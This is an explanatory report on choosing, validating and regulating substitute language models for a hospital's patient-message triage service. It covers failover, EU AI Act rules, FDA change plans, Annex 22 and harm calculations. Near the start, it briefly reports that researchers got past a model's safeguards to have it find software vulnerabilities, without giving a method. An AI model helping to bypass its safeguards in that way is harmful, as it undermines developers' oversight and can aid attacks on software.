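A decision can remove a model from every host at once. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barring foreign nationals from the model reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that everyone lost access because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

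The suspension also covered the copies of Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. When Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms on 1 July, it was still working to re-enable those copies. A hospital with Fable 5 on four separate hosts would have been well prepared for a power cut, but in June it would have lost access on all four. Opus 4.8, a less similar substitute from the same developer, remained available throughout.

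A broader order could have covered the substitutes as well. The government acted after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and it argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that argument, but a rule based on what a model can do would still be more likely to cover a substitute that closely matches the validated model's abilities.

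### Choosing between likeness and difference

No single substitute protects against every cause. The table shows whether each type would help.

| What goes wrong | Same model on another host | Another model from the same developer | Model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host's machines fail | Yes | If it runs on other machines | Usually |
| An order withdraws one model everywhere | No | Yes | Yes |
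| An order covers all models with a certain ability | No | If it lacks the ability | If it lacks the ability |
| The validated model misreads a message | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes, perhaps more often |
| The hospital's prompt leaves out an urgent symptom | No | Rarely | Rarely |

The cause in the last row is easy to overlook because it lies inside the hospital. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification that all the agents had received. The hospital's prompt is its specification. If the prompt lists urgent symptoms but omits sudden loss of vision, models from three developers may all label a message reporting it as routine. The hospital can fix this by correcting the prompt, which costs far less than paying for another model.

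In failover, only the substitute answers, so the number of wrong answers depends on its error rate. If it is wrong on 5% of 500 rerouted messages, it makes 25 errors, whether or not the validated model would have made the same ones. There is some benefit if the two models make similar errors, because existing safeguards will still apply. For example, the nurses' extra check on messages about chest pain, which the validated model often misses, will also help with a substitute that has similar weaknesses.

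If both models read every message, differences between them help catch urgent messages that one model would miss. Suppose each model misses 5% of the 300 urgent messages a month, and the service files a message only if both label it routine. Alone, either model would miss 15. Together, they would miss fewer than one if their errors were independent, about seven at Chen's correlation for different model families, and 15 if one were a copy of the other. This would require a second model call for every message, and nurses would receive more routine messages because either model could raise a false alarm.

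The same model can't be both checker and substitute at once, because if it takes over when the validated model goes down, its labels go unchecked. The service should then stop filing messages based on one model's label alone, or the hospital needs a third model. If nurses can read every message during a short outage, a second model that makes different errors will probably do more good as a daily checker than as a substitute.

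## Regulatory rules and the argument for accepting a substitute

A hospital that has chosen and tested a substitute may also have to satisfy a regulator before using it. Most rules about changing a model are written for cases where someone plans the change, tests the new version and keeps it. An automatic switch can begin and end within ten minutes, before anyone has completed the paperwork.

### Backups and modifications under the EU AI Act

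The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that supplies it, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the hospital's message-sorting service is high-risk, the hospital is the provider because it built the service for its own use.

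*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) allows a provider to make a system robust through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". The Act therefore permits a substitute but doesn't require one. *Recital 75*, in the Act's explanatory introduction (artificialintelligenceact.eu), describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its operation safely when something goes wrong, so a plan to stop the service might also qualify.

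Article 15 also requires consistent performance, and the provider has to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If the hospital declared that the service catches 90% of urgent messages and the substitute catches 84%, the declaration would be wrong whenever the substitute was running.

A switch could also count as a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The definition sets no minimum duration, so even a ten-minute switch to an unassessed model could meet it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* is worded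 more broadly, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture.

The Act exempts changes that a provider has determined in advance for a system that continues to learn in use. Replacing one fixed model with another isn't learning, so the hospital can't rely on this exemption. But it could argue that the change was "foreseen or planned" under the definition if the initial assessment named the substitute, included its test results and set out when the service would switch.

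Schnurr considers a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version and significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to define that assessment broadly, although a broad one takes more work. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

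A hospital that bought its service from a vendor would also take a risk if it set up its own failover to a model the vendor had never assessed. If this change were a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

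### Models judged similarly safe or safer

The EU also has a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A developer that signs the code has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. For example, the developer doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents for that model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

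The developer may also skip evaluation by outside experts if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one that complies with the code. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this judgement depends on comparable benchmark results and similar characteristics, such as architecture. Usually only a developer that made both models has the information needed to compare them this way.

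This rule lets a developer carry evidence from one model to another, but the evidence concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm. A weaker model can easily be as safe as a stronger one in this sense, because it is less useful to someone building a weapon, but it may still miss more of the hospital's urgent messages. The rule also governs what a developer does before releasing a model, not which model answers a particular request.

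### Change control for medical devices in the United States

Many medical devices reach the US market through substantial equivalence. The manufacturer shows that its device has the same intended use as a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and is just as safe and effective. The technology may differ if the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. The new device can later serve as a predicate, so small differences can build up, as they can in a chain of substitute models.

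A manufacturer that expects to update an AI device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan. IntuitionLabs' *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (2026), a guide from an AI company that serves the drug industry, describes the plan's three parts:

1. The description of modifications sets out the planned changes and the performance expected after them.
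2. The modification protocol gives the tests and the acceptance criteria that each change has to meet.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying to the FDA again. If it departs from the plan, selling the device would generally be illegal. US law also limits drift, because only the device as it was before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate for another device.

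The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in 2024 with lasting updates in mind. A manufacturer could try to include automatic switching to a named substitute, with tests and criteria for that model, but it would need the FDA's agreement first. A model that the provider chose only when rerouting a request would be hard to include, because the manufacturer could not have tested it.

### Drug factories and banks

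The strictest text on language models is *Annex 22*, a draft from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, that would add rules on AI to the EU's guidelines for manufacturing medicines. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use language models for critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, because such models can give different outputs for the same input. For other tasks, a qualified person must be responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

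The draft has the clearest rule on substitutions for the AI models it allows. The manufacturer must document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, decide whether to retest, and fully justify any decision not to. It must also be able to detect unauthorised changes. The draft makes no exception for brief changes.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) may relax the ban. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable in drug manufacturing. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, one question for the experts was how a manufacturer could see its suppliers' changes when the AI runs in the cloud. In early November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reported that Annex 22 was still a draft and that the final version was expected by the end of the year.

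US bank regulators have the most useful rule for an emergency. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, advises banks to validate a model before first using it. Under the guidance, a bank that urgently needs to use a model before validating it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

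However, this guidance excludes generative AI, and regulators won't criticise a bank simply for not following it. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the OCC and the other agencies that issued the guidance would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. For now, a bank that reroutes requests between language models can apply the emergency rule by analogy but can't claim that its regulator has approved this.

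| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Planned, lasting change | Switch lasting minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | New assessment if the change is substantial and unplanned | Backup allowed, but no exception for short changes |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025, voluntary | Lighter duties for a similarly safe model | Not covered |
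| FDA change control plans | Guidance final since 2024 | No new application if the plan covers the change | Only if the plan includes it |
| Draft Annex 22 | Final text expected by the end of 2026 | Test again or justify not doing so | Same rule as for lasting changes |
| US bank guidance | Issued in April 2026, not enforceable | Validate before first use | Urgent use possible with limits, but not for generative AI |

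### Four ways to treat the substitute

The most cautious way to use a substitute is to validate it as a new system. Recital 128 comes close to this position for unplanned changes. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a provider's update can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change in its code, and that a significant shift may call for reassessment. The best argument for full validation is that nobody can list every property that safety depends on. Trying the substitute with real staff and procedures may reveal a problem that a short list of tests would miss.

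The main objection to full revalidation after every model update is cost. IntuitionLabs considers it unaffordable because providers release updates so often. Revalidation can also be too slow. Anthropic changed its substitute for biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 within five months, so a hospital that took six months to validate Opus 4.8 would have finished after the change.

A less expensive approach is to accept the substitute within tested limits. The FDA's change control plans work this way, and IntuitionLabs recommends something similar for drug companies, with a fixed set of test cases and acceptance criteria written before the new model runs. The hospital then makes the difficult decisions before an outage, when it has time, and focuses its tests on the differences between the models.

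The limits may not cover effects outside the model. Schnurr describes a hospital with four linked AI systems, one of which estimates surgical risk. Its provider retrains it on newer patients under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. Two other systems, which advise on anaesthesia and watch for deterioration after the operation, use its scores but were validated on the old ones. Their performance may get worse even though they have not changed. A substitute can cause the same problem if another system relies on its labels.

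The hospital could instead run the substitute only in a degraded mode, with fewer tasks and more human checks. This resembles the Federal Reserve's advice on urgent use. The argument for it is that the hospital needs less evidence to accept the substitute if a person will catch its errors.

Breeden, in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, doubts that people will catch errors, citing psychological studies showing that people who watch for rare failures become less alert and start to rely on the automated answer. A nurse who approves 100 correct labels in a row may well approve the wrong one that follows, whereas a nurse who reads a message before seeing any label is doing ordinary work rather than watching for rare failures.

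Finally, the hospital could stop the service until the validated model returns. The draft of Annex 22 is similarly cautious, but it would ban language models from critical work altogether. EMA also asked its experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough. Stopping the service is the only one of the four approaches that requires no evidence about the substitute, but someone would still have to read the messages that arrive in the meantime.

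The hospital's best choice depends mostly on how long the switch lasts. Tested limits and extra checks are reasonable for an outage of hours or a couple of days. A substitute that runs for weeks, or receives certain requests every day, should go through the same validation as the first model. Stopping makes sense if the hospital has no tested substitute, or if the outage is so short that waiting does little harm.

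### Running the fallback alongside the main model

In an abstract on the University of Edinburgh Business School's website, Breeden of Deep Future Analytics argues that a bank or insurer should set limits in advance at which it will disconnect its AI, and have a fallback that can start immediately. If staff are the fallback, they have to be trained and available on demand. If the fallback is another model, the company has to deploy and monitor it alongside the main one, which would keep evidence about the substitute up to date.

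Breeden compares this to the champion-challenger approach, in which both models receive every case but only the champion's answers count. Under this approach, the hospital would keep the substitute in hot standby as the challenger.

In the hospital's earlier invented figures, the validated model files about 6,000 messages unread each month, six of them urgent, and leaves 4,000 for the nurses, including 294 urgent ones. With the old cut-off of 0.9, the substitute would file 60 urgent messages. Nurses read at least 54 of those, so the hospital would discover the problem within days and without harm to anyone. With its own cut-off of 0.97, the substitute would file only about six urgent ones.

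The comparison can't reveal urgent messages that both models would file, so nurses also need to read a random sample of the messages on which the models agree.

Breeden also argues that monitoring should take priority over validation, because language models produce new text that nobody can test in advance. This is more convincing for the hospital's assistant, which answers open questions, than for a service that chooses between two labels. But monitoring finds many errors only after they have affected a patient, and a two-day outage may be over before a rare error appears. The hospital therefore needs to test the substitute before using it and monitor it afterwards.

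### An assurance case for the hospital

An assurance case for the substitute needs a claim narrow enough for the hospital to support. The hospital could claim that, when the validated model is unavailable, the approved substitute can sort messages for up to two days while filing no more than one urgent message unread on average. This claim covers only failover. If a safety filter blocks the validated model, the message goes to a nurse, because the hospital has not tested the substitute on messages that trigger filters. The claim doesn't need to cover the substitute continuing another model's work, because each message is a separate request.

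The hospital's approved list should then identify the substitute by its dated model version, host, prompt, settings and cut-off, and give the date of its last test. The hospital should not let the provider choose the substitute through a default setting. It should assess any second substitute separately.

The next step is to gather evidence for each property on which the claim depends. All the limits in the table are invented.

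| Property | Evidence | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages filed unread | Substitute sorts 5,000 old messages with its own cut-off | At most 0.4% of filed messages, allowing for chance |
| Urgent messages recognised | Both models label the same old urgent messages | Substitute no more than two points worse |
| Nurses' workload | Share of the 5,000 messages left for nurses | At most 65% |
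| Children, and patients who don't write in English | A separate test for each group | Substitute no more than two points worse |
| Missing or unreadable labels | Test through the live gateway and software | Every such message reaches a nurse |
| Identity of the substitute | 20 stored messages every day | Same labels, and confidence within 0.02 |

The first row determines the time limit. Suppose the substitute files 2,000 of the 5,000 old messages, and three of those are urgent. That is 0.15%, but with so few errors the true rate could be as high as 0.39%, the upper 95% confidence bound. The substitute would file about 133 messages a day, so at that rate it might file about 0.5 urgent ones a day. Over two days that comes to one, the most the hospital will accept. More test messages with the same error rate would lower the upper bound and allow a longer limit.

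Operating limits keep the service within what the hospital has tested. The fixed rule that sends messages about poisoning to nurses stays on. The substitute sorts messages but does not answer them. After two days, nurses read every message, even if the substitute seems to be working well.

The hospital also needs to know when a switch happens and whether it went as planned. For each message, the software should record the requested model, the model that answered, that model's version and confidence, and the cut-off applied. It should alert the nurse in charge when the substitute takes over and again after one day.

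Another alert can track the share of messages filed unread, which should be about 40%. If someone forgot to change the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.97, the share would be about 80%. If the alert is set to go off when the substitute files at least 11 of its first 14 messages (about an hour's worth) unread, it would catch the wrong cut-off about 70% of the time and give a false alarm in about one switch in 250.

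Nurses also read a random tenth of the messages that the substitute files, or about 27 over two days. If 5% of the filed messages were urgent, the nurses would have a 75% chance of seeing at least one. If only 0.5% were urgent, the chance would be 13%, so this check would probably catch a serious breakdown but miss a small decline.

Under a sensible rule in the draft of Annex 22, a manufacturer that tests a model less because a person checks its output must also monitor that person's consistency. The hospital could do the same for its nurses by mixing old urgent messages into their sample and counting how many they notice.

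Reviewing one message at a time can also miss a pattern. The Pharmaceutical Online article describes one of its author's clients, a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing problems. Staff approved the ratings one at a time, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site higher than medium. That site did packaging, but the tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. After every outage, the hospital should likewise compare the substitute's labels by topic, language and age group with what the validated model usually produces.

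The hospital repeats the full comparison twice a year and whenever either model, the prompt or a filter changes. It also tests the switch itself in weekly rehearsals. A substitute's approval expires if the hospital has not repeated the comparison for six months.

Finally, the software should refuse to switch in any of these cases:

- The version that answers is not on the approved list, or the software can't tell which version it is.
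- The last daily check failed or is more than 24 hours old.
- The fixed rule for poisonings or the record of which model answered isn't working.
- The messages are unlike those in the tests, for example because an epidemic has begun.
- The hospital disconnected the validated model because of a fault that the substitute may share.

If the software refuses, the messages go to the nurses, so the assurance case has to include the staff rota as evidence.

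### When the provider changes the substitute without notice

If the provider changes the approved version without telling the hospital, the assurance case still looks complete, but its test results no longer apply to the model that will take over.

Suppose the change makes the substitute overconfident, so that 0.75% of the messages it files are urgent. If it still files 133 messages a day, it would file about two urgent ones in two days, twice what the hospital accepted. The alert on the share of filed messages would not go off. There is only an 18% chance that the random tenth the nurses check would include an urgent message. The 20 daily test messages might all still be labeled correctly, although a shift in confidence could show up if the hospital records it. The outage would probably end before anyone noticed the problem.

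Providers promise notice before they retire a model. In September 2026, IntuitionLabs listed notice periods of at least 60 days for Anthropic's models and at least six months for OpenAI's generally available models, but as little as two weeks for OpenAI's previews. Microsoft gives at least 60 days for generally available models on its AI platform. Sixty days is enough for the hospital to run its stored messages on a new substitute, but not to collect a new set of urgent messages.

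These promises cover retirement, but a model can change in other ways. A model name without a date may later point to a newer version, so the hospital should use a dated one. Anthropic warns that even a dated model can behave slightly differently after infrastructure updates, though its weights stay the same. A provider can also adjust a safety filter, as Anthropic did in August 2026. And a notice period doesn't protect the hospital from a government order like the one that removed Fable 5.

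On some of Microsoft's plans, the platform automatically moves a customer to a newer model when the old one retires, unless the customer has switched this off. Automatic upgrades may be convenient for a busy main model, but switching them off is safer for a substitute that rarely runs. The substitute will then stop working when its model retires, and the next daily check will reveal the failure. An upgraded substitute may pass that check and still behave differently on real messages.

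The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor might not reveal a model's code, data or methods, and advises banks to keep checking that the model is accurate and fit for purpose. The hospital could also ask for a contract that requires notice of any change to the weights, filters, host or hidden instructions, but a large provider might not agree to this for one customer.

The hospital could instead run an open model on its own machines as the substitute. It would then control every update, and the January results would still apply in July if it had changed nothing. An open model may be less accurate, but the hospital can measure the difference in advance. If the hospital can't control the substitute's version or get reliable notice of changes, it should not claim that the substitute can safely file messages that no nurse has read. It could still use the substitute to sort messages by urgency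 while nurses read them all.

### Comparing the harm of switching with the harm of an outage

The hospital can compare stopping with switching by scoring the harm from delayed and wrongly filed messages on the same scale. For example, filing an urgent message unread might count as 100 points of harm, and each hour that an urgent message waits might count as one point.

If urgent messages arrive at a rate of u per hour and the outage lasts T hours, the average message waits T/2 hours. With c points of harm per hour of waiting, the total harm from the delay is

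c × u × T² / 2

Let e be the number of extra urgent messages per hour that the substitute files, compared with the validated model, and L the harm from each. The extra harm from switching is then

L × e × T

The harm from waiting grows with the square of the outage's length, while the harm from switching grows in proportion to it. Waiting is therefore better at first, if the substitute is worse than the validated model, and switching becomes better after

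T = 2 × L × e / (c × u)

In the 36-hour outage, 15 urgent messages arrive, or 0.417 an hour. With the old cut-off, the substitute files three urgent messages instead of the validated model's 0.3, so e is 2.7/36, or 0.075 an hour. Switching and waiting are equally harmful when the outage lasts 2 × 100 × 0.075 / 0.417, or 36 hours. In any shorter outage, leaving the messages in the queue does less harm than switching with the old cut-off.

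With its own cut-off, the substitute is expected to file at most as many urgent messages as the validated model, so switching is better from the start. If the hospital uses the upper bound of 0.39% instead, switching becomes better after about six hours.

The table gives the total harm in points. The figures for waiting include the urgent messages that the validated model will misfile when it returns and sorts the queue. The last row assumes that there are enough nurses, that they make no mistakes, and that urgent messages wait half an hour longer than usual.

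| Option | 2-hour outage | 36-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, and sort the queue afterwards | 2.5 | 300 |
| Substitute with the old cut-off | 17 | 300 |
| Substitute with its own cut-off, best estimate | 1.7 | 30 |
| Substitute with its own cut-off, upper bound | 4.3 | 78 |
| Nurses read every message | 0.4 | 7.5 |

If nurses are available, they are the best option for both outage lengths. The longer outage would require about ten extra hours of their work. If those hours come from an emergency ward, the comparison should also include the harm to patients there.

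The result also depends on how quickly an untreated patient gets worse. If each hour of delay counted as five points, the old cut-off would become the better choice after about seven hours instead of 36. A single hourly figure is a poor fit for a poisoned child, for whom the first hour may matter more than the next ten. The fixed rule should send the message about that child to a nurse whichever option the hospital chooses for other messages.
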